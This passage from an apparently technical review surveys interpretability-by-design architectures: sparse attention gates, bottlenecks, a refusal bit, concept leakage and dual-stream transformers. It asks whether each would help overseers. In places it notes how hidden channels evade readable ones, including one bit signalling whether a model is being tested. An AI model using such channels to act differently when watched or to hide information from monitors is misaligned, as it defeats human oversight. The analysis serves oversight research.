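The gate is 1 (open) with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 (closed) otherwise, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is open 88% of the time when the product of the query and key is 2, and 0.7% of the time when it is −5. The layer multiplies each ordinary softmax weight by its gate. The gates add no parameters, so the original model's weights load unchanged.

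As in Gao and colleagues' circuit search, a smooth approximation stands in for the jump between 0 and 1 when the program computes gradients. The *expected* number of open edges in a layer is simply the sum of the probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}|A| = \sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j).$$

Training minimises this number, added up over all layers, while keeping the prediction loss $CE$ at or below a ceiling $\tau$. One could instead charge a fixed price per edge, but the right price is hard to guess, and in SPARTAN too high a price left a model with no connections at all. Both methods therefore let the balance adjust itself:

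$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_\theta\;\Big[\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(CE-\tau)\Big].$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters. $\lambda$ grows when the loss is above the ceiling, which shifts training toward prediction, and shrinks when the loss is below it, which leads the model to close more edges. The loss jumped about 100,000 steps into one run, and the pressure to close edges weakened until the model had recovered.

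A closed gate still lets a little information through, at most one number per head and token. The gate acts after the softmax, so the closed position's score still counts in the sum that sets the strength of the open edges. It isn't known whether trained models use this information.

### How many edges remained

| Model | Length of training texts | Edges left open | Open edges per token, per head | Loss |
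|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 tokens | 0.22% | 0.07 | ceiling 3.50, originally 3.48 |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion) | 512 tokens | 0.44% | 1.1 | ceiling 2.29, originally 2.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (1 billion) | 8,192 tokens | about 0.4% | 16 | comparable to a dense model given the same extra training |

The fourth column is calculated from the second and third, assuming the percentages count only links that a left-to-right model could have. The first two models each had a final loss within 0.01 of the ceiling.

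Draye and colleagues say this keeps the original performance, which is nearly right. OLMo-7B's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. Under the rough conversion between loss and compute used earlier (an exponent of −0.05), the small rises in loss correspond to compute ratios of about 0.89 for GPT-2 and 0.70 for OLMo-7B. The extra training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B on a single H100 processor. That is modest next to the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute for sparse weights, and the method was applied to a much larger model. However, the sparse model doesn't run faster, because it still compares every pair of tokens to decide which gates to open.

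The models differ more in their number of open edges than the percentages suggest. GPT-2 has 144 heads and about 10 open edges per token across the whole model, few enough for a person to check. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads and more than 1,100 open edges per token. If the share of open edges stays near 0.4% as texts get longer, the number per token grows in proportion to the text's length.

The Llama experiment was a preliminary test of longer texts. On two tasks of finding a planted fact, the sparse model scored 91.9% and 92.2%, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense model. Both tasks need only one fact from the text, so they are easy for a model with few links. Draye and colleagues leave interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open problem.

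Hard gates also remove a common source of confusion in attention maps. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to some token even when none is useful, and GPT-2's heads often default to the first token of the text. Hard gates let a head attend to no tokens. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token drops sharply after the first three layers and is about zero from the sixth onwards.

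### Adding and copying

The clearest example is a toy model with four layers of one attention head each, which Draye and colleagues trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers. With a fixed penalty on attention edges, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the two digits being added. In the second layer it attends to the carry, but only in sums that have one. A model trained without the penalty gets the same sums right, but it spreads information over all the positions, and its attention map shows no recognisable method. The sparse model's method is easier to recognise because column addition is already familiar.

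In the language models, they looked for the heads and edges that produced particular answers. One prompt gives GPT-2 a string of letters, then repeats it without the last letter, which the model has to supply. Transformers usually do this with two kinds of head. A previous-token head writes each token's identity onto the position after it. An induction head then attends to a position marked with the current token's identity and copies the token there.

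To find the heads involved, the program runs the prompt alongside a corrupted version with a different answer. It swaps in activity from the corrupted run one component at a time, measures how far the model's preference for the right answer falls, and ranks the components by the size of the drop. It then keeps the top-ranked components and freezes the rest, adjusting the cutoff to find how many account for 90% of the preference. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy the letter, and the sparse one needed 9. Most of the nine show the induction pattern cleanly, with each token attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance.

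On the other tasks, such as completing "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The drop in heads is better evidence of simpler computation than the drop in edges. Sparse GPT-2 has roughly 450 times fewer open edges overall, so its circuits would contain fewer edges even if the computation were no simpler. Zhang's pruned image classifiers had smaller circuits for that reason.

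Drori's warning that a circuit can work without describing the full model also applies to the circuits Draye and colleagues found. Because their method ranks components one at a time, it is less likely than Drori's search to find a combination that works by chance. But for each model they chose whichever way of freezing the other components gave the smaller circuit, and they report no test like the bracket-counting one, in which a circuit predicted errors that nobody had yet seen.

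### Tracing influence between concepts

Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which explain a single prediction in terms of concepts. To build one, researchers replace the feed-forward layers with an approximation made of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept, and connect two features when one directly influences the other. If the features are at different tokens, attention heads must have carried the influence. In a dense model, dozens of heads may each carry part of it, so the graph shows that "large" influenced "small" but doesn't usably explain how.

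Draye and colleagues measure a head's share of a connection by recomputing the connection without that head and taking the difference. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads in the sparse GPT-2 account for 80% of the influence that the features at "large" have on the answer "small". All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position. In the dense model, it takes more than forty heads to account for the same share. The researchers could then also examine why the heads attend to the positions they do. They found that features for size and for opposites drive the keys, and features for words in quotation marks drive the queries.

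Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of a connection took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. Closed edges have no share to measure, so computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. This speedup is useful whether or not smaller circuits matter. The graphs cover only GPT-2, because training the features for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute. By the researchers' own measure, the features capture only a little over 80% of what the model does.

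### Would an overseer see more?

The language-model tasks in these experiments are copying letters, choosing names, completing years and filling in a function's documentation. None of the experiments used sparse attention to catch a model misbehaving. Getting from these results to better oversight would take several more steps, some of which look doubtful.

An open edge shows where information came from but not what it was. By the later layers, a position has gathered information from many others, and each edge in OLMo-7B can pass on 128 numbers computed from it. Penalizing edges during training creates an incentive to send more information through each remaining edge, but I know of no measurement of whether this happens.

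SPARTAN instead penalizes the number of *paths* across layers. Suppose ten tokens send information to one position, and ten later tokens read from it. That makes 20 edges but 100 two-step paths. SPARTAN penalizes such a relay heavily, while Draye and colleagues' penalty, which adds up edges layer by layer, penalizes it lightly. Someone tracing an answer back through the relay would find it hard to tell which of the ten sources mattered.

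Older evidence is also discouraging. Meister and colleagues trained small text classifiers whose attention could give weights of exactly zero. With or without sparsity, the hidden states that the attention weighted mixed information from many input words, so attending to only a few positions did not mean that only a few words were influential. On film reviews, attention weights agreed less with the measured importance of each word as the attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues also conclude that sparsity spread importance over more words, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign from what that conclusion requires. They cite a contrary result from Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made explanations more useful.

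Those classifiers used sparse attention only on top of layers that had already mixed information from different words. Draye and colleagues put gates in every layer, so in principle, with enough work, a reader can trace the mixed information back to its sources. This answers part of the objection, at least for models as small as GPT-2.

A sparse model is also a poor guide to the dense model it came from. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40–50%, but individual edges overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. Draye and colleagues regard this as intended, since they want the model to reorganise its computation. But a developer who wants explanations of the sparse model to hold for the deployed model has to deploy the sparse one.

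The loss ceiling limits the average loss on ordinary text, so a behaviour that rarely appears there can change a lot without moving the average. The two models may therefore behave differently in the cases an overseer cares about. Draye and colleagues advise against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

### Attention that a model declares in writing

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that was designed for speed but comes closer to readable attention in a large model. The method splits a long prompt into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens and instructs the model to write down which ones it is about to use. The model can name particular segments, select the whole text, or work only from what it has written so far. The software then blocks attention to any segments the model did not select.

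The method needs no training. Averaged over 15 long-text tasks, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.1% for Gemma-4-31B and from 84.9% to 82.8% for Qwen-3.6-27B, while the models attended to about half of the preceding tokens. Ho and colleagues selected these tasks, and on six others the method either reduced accuracy or failed to reduce the number of tokens attended to. On the longest texts, Gemma-4-31B kept about 95% of its usual accuracy. The smallest Gemma model kept only 29% of its usual accuracy across the 15 tasks, largely because it often failed to follow the required format.

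The software enforces the declarations, which makes them more trustworthy than a model's unaided account of what it used. But hidden segments can still influence the answer. The model processes the whole prompt with full attention before it starts to write, so the stored results at a visible position may contain information from a blocked one. Ho and colleagues suspect this happens, but they found no evidence either way in the one transcript they examined for it. Gemma also wrote about 26% of its output with the whole text visible, and every later step could attend to that part.

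## Bottlenecks that limit how much information a layer may pass

A bottleneck limits how much information a layer can pass on. It can add noise to a vector, reduce it to a few bits, or rewrite it in terms of concepts that people have labelled. Sparse attention, by contrast, limits how many tokens a head can draw on, but not how much information it can take from each one.

### Charging for information

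A network computes its vectors to as many digits as the hardware stores, so it is hard to say how much information a vector transmits. The variational information bottleneck solves this by adding noise. A small encoder network turns the vector into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of several new numbers. The program draws each number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a decoder network turns the results back into a vector of the original size. Later layers receive only this decoded vector.

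If the encoder always outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sample is pure noise and reveals nothing. That option is free. For anything else, training adds a charge equal to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a single number it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The charges for separate numbers add up, and training minimises

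$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\beta$ is the price of information. At $\beta = 0$ information is free. At a high $\beta$, it pays to send only what reduces the task loss by more than it costs.

Suppose the encoder has one number with which to signal "yes" or "no", both equally likely. It uses a positive mean for "yes" and the same mean with a minus sign for "no":

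| Mean | Standard deviation | Charge in bits | How often a reader can tell which it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% (guessing) |
| ±0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 71% |
| ±1 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 98% |
| ±1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | nearly always |

The average penalty is an upper limit on the information sent, and it can exceed the actual amount. In the last row, the penalty is 3.33, even though a yes-or-no message can't contain more than one bit. Because the penalty is higher for clean signals, it pushes the model towards noisy ones.

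### A price on every attention write

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, put one of these bottlenecks on every attention head of ViT-Tiny, an image classifier with about 5.5 million parameters. ViT-Tiny cuts a picture into 196 patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. It has 12 layers with three heads each, so there are 36 bottlenecks. Each acts on a head's output just before it enters the residual stream. Only attention moves information between patches, so the bottlenecks limit all communication between them.

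On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary ViT-Tiny classified 78.2% correctly, and one with its attention removed classified 69.2% correctly. Allowing about one nat of information per ten patches, or about 28 bits per picture, recovered one or two of those nine points. Ten times as much information recovered about two more. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the information over much of the range, so each further gain of about two points required about ten times more information. With $\beta$ at zero, the model was still up to one point less accurate than the ordinary one, which suggests that the added modules themselves slightly reduce accuracy.

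At the highest penalty on information, $\beta = 10$, only one of the 36 heads sent a measurable amount. It was in the last layer, and its update carried less than half a nat for 99% of patches. Four heads were active at $\beta = 4$ and fourteen at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.01$ all 36 were active, and most patches received a distinct update rather than the same uninformative one.

The lone head at $\beta = 10$ sent a single number, which was most negative for patches that looked like part of a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch elsewhere in the same picture. The number fell with four copies, and fell further with 16 and then 64. Models trained from two other random starts also developed a head that seemed to respond to repetition. This account of what the head communicates is well supported, but the model performs only slightly better than one without attention.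 Murphy acknowledges the wide gap between such models and the densely communicating ones near full accuracy. A conference version, *Transformers as Communication Systems*, extends the measurements to models trained without class labels.

Limiting the information passed between positions may harm language models much more than image models. A single patch is often enough to identify what a photograph shows, whereas a language model without attention could only predict each token from the one before it.

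A channel with a tight limit can also still be harmful, since one bit is enough to signal to later layers whether the model is being tested. Bottlenecks also restrict information that overseers would like to keep equally. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla studied bottlenecks in reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Compression removed the spurious features entirely but also weakened the safety-relevant ones, and standard reward models had a higher average score on a general benchmark than the compressed ones.

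### A single bit for refusal

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) uses a binary code as the bottleneck and gives one of its bits a fixed meaning. The code is produced by a module inserted halfway up Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with 1 billion parameters. An encoder in the module reads the hidden states for the whole prompt and outputs a safety bit $s$, which is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", along with further bits $u$ that have no assigned meaning. The module turns this code into a vector $r$ at each position. An attention step then takes its queries from the lower layers' hidden states $h$ and its keys and values from $r$, and the upper layers receive its output.

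Training had two stages:

1. The encoder learned to set $s$ from 36,000 prompts, half of them harmless and half known to have drawn unsafe answers. A KL charge pushed each of the other bits towards a coin flip.
2. With the encoder frozen, the rest of the module and small adapters in the upper layers learned to obey the bit. Feng and colleagues took 9,000 harmless prompts and used each one twice, with a helpful answer when $s = 1$ and a stock refusal when $s = 0$. The prompt was the same both times, so only the safety bit could indicate which answer to give.

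They then tested the model on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, written to sound dangerous, and 200 that really are unsafe.

| Version | Answered harmless prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the encoder | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The bit works well as a switch, but the encoder sets it badly on borderline prompts. For example, it classified "How can I kill a Python process?" as unsafe.

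On three collections of harmful questions, each asked in four styles, the average attack success rate fell from 24.1% to 2.2%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0–0.7%, which leaves out the hardest collection, AdversarialQA, where the rate was 6.4%. Adding a distracting suffix to those questions raised the rate to about 20%, compared with 5.8% for a model fine-tuned only on the helpful answers. The model also refuses two-thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts, which makes the low averages less impressive. It would be more informative to compare it with the unmodified model behind an ordinary prompt classifier, since the encoder does much the same job.

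General ability suffered, most of all in arithmetic:

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned on the helpful answers | Safe Transformer, $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.0% | 73.0% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 44.8% | 45.7% | 40.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 46.2% | 45.6% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 36.1% | 33.6% | 24.0% |

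Most of the 12-point drop on GSM8K probably comes from the module or the refusal training. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the lack of mathematics in their training data, but the fine-tuned model learned from the same helpful answers and lost only 2.5 points.

### What the readable bit leaves out

A labelled bit is a poor guide to behaviour if unlabelled bits can carry the same judgement. Feng and colleagues prevent this by drawing the unlabelled bits, $u$, at random, independently of the prompt, both in the second stage of training and whenever the finished model runs. These bits therefore can't carry any information about the prompt, and in practice they only vary the wording. Ten random draws produced nine different sets of health tips, but the same answer every time about the capital of France.

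The prompt's content still has to reach the upper layers through the hidden states $h$. These are unrestricted, so they can also carry whatever the lower layers computed about danger, and the results suggest that the upper layers use this information. With the bit forced to 1, the model still refused 39% of unsafe prompts, almost as many as the original. The second stage used only harmless prompts, so it did not train the upper layers to stop reacting to unsafe ones.

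The bit is therefore one of several causes of refusal. An overseer who sees a 0 can expect a refusal, but can't tell from a 1 whether the model will refuse. The program also sets the bit once, from the prompt, and doesn't update it during the answer, so the bit would still read 1 if the answer turned harmful halfway through.

### Labelled units with unlabelled contents

In a concept bottleneck model, information can escape through the labelled units themselves. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the species from those concepts. A person can inspect the concepts and correct a wrong one. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trace the idea to 2009 and describe three ways of training these models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Independent*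 training teaches the two halves separately, the second from true concept values. *Sequential* training teaches the second half from the first half's predictions. *Joint* training teaches both at once by minimising

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

A predicted concept is usually a number such as 0.93. Both 0.93 and 0.97 count as "yes" when someone checks the model's concepts, but a jointly trained model can learn to use the difference to pass on other information, which is called concept leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a unit labelled "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

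Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a predicted concept $\hat c_i$ reveals about the answer $y$ than the true concept $c_i$ does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$I$ is the information that two quantities share, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer. If knowing the true concept removes 30% of that uncertainty and knowing the model's version removes 50%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures the extra information that concepts carry about each other.

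Leakage may not show up in a model's accuracy at all. On a synthetic task, Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models, one that passed on its concepts as probabilities and one that passed them on as unbounded scores. Both got over 99% of concepts and 99% of answers right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, but the second fell 30 percentage points short because it had come to depend on information that the true concepts don't contain. Across eight datasets, correlations between the leakage score above and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

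*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage more simply, as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from true concepts. This misses leakage too small to push accuracy above that limit. A near-zero score on Parisini and colleagues' measures can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed them for four designs, and one scored far lower than the rest, at 0.0017, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

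### Stopping the leak or living with it

Independent training with strict yes-or-no concepts prevents leakage by construction. Raising $\lambda$ in joint training reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never reached zero and that very high values of $\lambda$ hurt task performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) covers another remedy, which is to add unlabelled units to the bottleneck so that training pushes less extra information into the labelled ones.

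A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested small image classifiers that identify bird species from 22 labelled concepts. An independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. Adding 500 unlabelled units raised this to 73.3%, while predictions of the labelled concepts stayed almost as accurate.

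Correcting the concepts often has little or no effect on the predictions of models with so many extra units. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalizes the mistakes a model makes after the program inserts the true concept values. With this loss, corrections improved the predictions. The model trained with it also relied on concepts similar to those used by the strict model. Of the five units with the largest weights for a given species, the two models shared 4.3 on average. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a model with the extra units but without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

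Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and that a strict model with missing concepts predicts much worse without giving a more complete explanation. This is persuasive if the aim is a model that people can correct, but less so if an overseer needs to know what else influenced the answer. The gain of 26 percentage points came with 500 unlabelled units, and many small weights can together matter more than the five largest.

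In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no reward for predicting concepts also became correctable once trained with the additional loss, so a successful correction proves little. Parisini and colleagues likewise point out that failure under correction reveals leakage, but success doesn't rule it out.

### A concept bottleneck in a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. A concept module between the last layer and the output rewrites the final hidden state as

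$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

The developers took several precautions against leakage. During pretraining, they replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones, always at first and about half the time later. This gave the model less opportunity to encode other information in its concept values. A penalty discouraged overlap between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, and randomly dropping parts of the remainder, $\varepsilon$, discouraged the model from relying on it.

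In the finished model, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. But that figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people could read. Removing $\varepsilon$ would have raised the figure to 100% by definition, but the developers kept it because models of about 1 billion parameters lost too much capability without it.

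The separation between labelled and unlabelled concepts also weakened in the last third of pretraining, when the model was relying more on its own predicted concepts and training had become harder. Smaller trial runs had not shown this problem. The penalty detects only linear overlap, so the labelled and unlabelled concepts could still share information nonlinearly when the penalty is low.

Controlling the model through the concepts worked inconsistently. The developers took a late pretraining checkpoint and added a chosen concept's vector to its hidden states. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept appeared more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but text quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). For about a third of the concepts, no strength of intervention activated the corresponding unit. The developers attributed this to pretraining without such interventions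 and added them to a later training phase.

The module makes up only about 4% of Steerling's parameters. In smaller models trained with and without it, the developers found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Those comparisons stop at about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly 1/250 of the compute used for Steerling, so the penalty at full size is an extrapolation.

The bottleneck's position also limits what an overseer can learn from it. Ordinary transformer layers below the bottleneck compute the concept values, and attention carries unlabelled hidden states between positions without sending them through it. The overseer can see that a concept raised the score of a particular word, but has to examine those lower layers to learn why the concept was active.

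## Separate streams and isolated attention heads

The concept module in Steerling-8B sits above an ordinary transformer, where every attention head and feed-forward layer writes to the same residual stream. Another approach is to have components write to separate streams. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) built small language models with one stream for attention output and another for feed-forward output. They also limited how much the attention heads can exchange.

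### Two streams

At each token position the model keeps two vectors of the same size, and their sum takes the place of the usual residual stream:

$$x = x_t + x_e.$$

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the feed-forward layers add to it. Leaving out normalisation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(x^{(\ell)},\, x_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x_t^{(\ell+1)} + x_e^{(\ell)}\big).$$

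Attention in the dual-stream model computes its queries and keys from the sum of the streams but its values from the token stream alone, so no head can copy a feed-forward layer's output to another position. In the earlier example, "The capital of France is", a feed-forward layer in an ordinary transformer can look up "Paris" at the position of "France", and a head can carry the result to "is". In the dual-stream model, the result stays at "France", so a head has to carry "France" itself to "is", where a feed-forward layer can do the lookup.

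But the streams are separate only in how the model writes to them. Queries, keys and feed-forward inputs all depend on both streams, so anything in one stream can affect what the model writes to the other. The lookup at "France" can still change the key there, and therefore how strongly heads at "is" attend to "France". Someone who inspected only the token stream would see what attention had moved, but couldn't tell why it had moved it.

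A stricter version freezes the token stream at the original embeddings and sends attention's output to the context stream too. Heads can then retrieve information only from the original words, so an attention pattern shows directly which words a position drew on. The drawback is that attention and feed-forward layers once again write to the same stream.

### Four levels of mixing between heads

A model with 512 numbers per vector and eight heads can divide each vector into eight blocks of 64, one per head. In an ordinary transformer, the matrices that produce the values and the heads' outputs mix numbers from all the blocks. Kerce and Fox compare four options:

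| Level | What the matrix can do | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | pass every block on unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | transform each block using only that block | $8 \times 64^2 = 32{,}768$ |
| Kronecker | add whole blocks together, each multiplied by a single number | $8^2 = 64$ |
| Dense | combine any numbers in any way | $512^2 = 262{,}144$ |

Suppose there are two heads with two numbers each, $(3, 1)$ and $(4, -2)$. Kronecker mixing needs only a 2×2 table of weights, which expands into the full matrix like this:

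$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\otimes I = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5&0\\0&1&0&0.5\\0&0&2&0\\0&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first block becomes $(3,1) + 0.5\,(4,-2) = (5, 0)$, and the second becomes $2\,(4,-2) = (8,-4)$. The small table shows that the first head receives half of the second head's block, and the second receives nothing from the first. Independent mixing would instead use only the two 2×2 squares on the diagonal. It could swap the numbers within a block, turning $(3,1)$ into $(1,3)$, but couldn't bring in anything from the other head.

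The Kronecker and independent levels restrict different things. Kerce and Fox rank Kronecker as the more expressive of the two, which is wrong for a single matrix, because no Kronecker matrix can swap the numbers within every block it receives, as an independent matrix can.

The name "independent" also overstates the separation. The mixing levels apply to the values, the heads' outputs and the feed-forward layers, but the queries and keys use dense matrices in every version, so even in the strictest model each head's attention pattern depends on numbers from all the blocks.

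### What the restrictions cost

Kerce and Fox trained six-layer models of roughly 23 to 29 million parameters on grade-school teaching materials:

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in feed-forward layers | Validation loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

By the rough conversion used earlier, the smallest and largest rises correspond to compute ratios of about 0.6 and 0.2.

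The dense baseline in this table already has two streams, so the percentages don't include the increase in loss from splitting one stream into two. A separate experiment, with Kronecker mixing throughout, gave a loss of 2.58 with one stream, 2.67 with two, and 2.66 with a frozen token stream, so splitting raised the loss by about 3%. If this increase multiplies with the one in the table, the design that Kerce and Fox recommend has a loss around 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's, with a compute ratio of about 0.3.

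These differences are small, and the losses vary a lot between experiments. With Kronecker mixing, six heads, the same vocabulary size and the same number of passes through the data, the loss is 2.48 in one experiment and 2.84 in another. The percentages are therefore only safe to compare within one experiment.

The restrictions hurt performance more on another dataset. In a companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), a standard model trained on simple children's stories reached a loss of 1.81. A model with a frozen token stream and independent attention reached 1.91, and one that also had independent feed-forward layers reached 2.10, 16% higher than the standard model. Some of that increase may be due to size, since the last model had 13.4 million parameters and the standard one had 22.2 million.

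### What the ablations show

Kerce and Fox tested whether the streams have different functions by removing each in turn from a trained model with a loss of 2.85. The loss rose to 3.89 (+36%) without the token stream and to 3.12 (+9.5%) without the context stream. They conclude that the token stream carries the essential content and the context stream refines it.

I don't think the gap between the two figures shows much, because the token stream contains the words themselves. The 3.89 is more informative, since a uniform guess over the smaller vocabulary, about 4,000 tokens, would have a loss of 8.3. So the context stream on its own contains a lot of information about the text, and because it starts at zero, all of that information must have come from the token stream. The streams also divide the model by type of operation rather than by subject, so switching one off can't remove a chosen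 ability, which modules tied to capabilities are meant to allow.

Another test multiplied the attention scores by 16 before the softmax, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. Loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent attention. Kerce and Fox take this robustness as a sign that the models learned discrete algorithms. But the dense model was about as robust as the others, so the limits on mixing can't be the cause of the robustness.

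They attribute Kronecker's advantage to the connections between heads, which may let one head make up for another's bad selection. If so, the same connections could also compensate when someone switches a head off, which would make oversight harder. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) describes this problem in ordinary transformers, where ablating a head that looks critical for capitalisation changes behaviour very little. To address it, Kerce proposes keeping the two streams and also giving every layer its own training signal.

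The companion paper comes closest to testing control. It uses sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", where "it" should refer to the key regardless of which object comes first. Kerce and Fox suppressed the heads that depended most on word order, then measured how far the model's preference for the key shifted. It shifted by 0.67 standard deviations in the standard model and 0.16 in the model with a frozen token stream and independent attention. So in the second model, they could disable one mechanism with less damage to another. However, they measured the preference by attention weights, so the result doesn't establish that the model's answers were less affected.

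The evidence for specialised heads is weaker. In the restricted model, the best head at linking pronouns to their nouns was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the best head in the standard model. The models differ mainly in where these heads are, since the restricted model's five best heads sit in two neighbouring layers. More restriction didn't help. For two of the three sentence pairs, no head in the fully independent model consistently picked out the right object in both orders.

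All of these tests measure loss, attention or the effects of ablation. Kerce and Fox did not test whether a person or an automated monitor could use the separated streams to predict or catch anything.

### Normalisation as a leak

Transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward step. Ordinary layer normalisation computes the scale from all the numbers at a position, so one head's block can affect another's even when no weight connects them.

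Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, work out how this happens. Suppose the stream stores a token's position in some dimensions and its type in others, perpendicular to the first. A head that reads only the position receives

$$\frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{\lvert x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}}\rvert}.$$

If the position part has length 12 and the type part has length 9, the total length is 15, and the head receives a signal of length 12/15 = 0.8. If the type part grows to 16, the total is 20 and the signal falls to 12/20 = 0.6, although the position is the same. The interference disappears only if the parts stay perpendicular and each keeps a constant length.

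Menary and colleagues tested how much such changes matter in models trained to add numbers. Altering the lengths of the vectors inside attention by up to about 10% made attention jump to a different token in about 1% of cases. This measures how fragile the circuits are to deliberate changes, not how often real interference breaks them. Normalising the queries, keys and values instead of the stream avoids the problem in theory, but models built that way did worse on sums unlike those in their training data.

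Kerce and Fox normalise each head's block separately, which stops normalisation from passing information between heads inside the layers. The final normalisation before the output is still the ordinary kind. The dense queries and keys also still connect the heads, and can carry much more information between them than normalisation can.

### Softmax linear units

A shared scale factor is only one number per position, which may sound too little to worry about. But, as mentioned in connection with sparse attention, normalisation can also enlarge signals that a restriction had made small. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, found signs of this at Anthropic, in models with up to 50 billion parameters. They had replaced the usual activation function in the feed-forward layers with

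$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

under which strong neurons suppress weak ones. The vector $(4,0,0,0)$ passes almost unchanged, while $(1,1,1,1)$ shrinks to a quarter of its size. A concept with its own neuron survives, and a concept spread over many neurons fades, which should discourage superposition.

On its own, the change made models perform like standard models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation directly after it restored performance to that of a standard model within about 5% of the same size.

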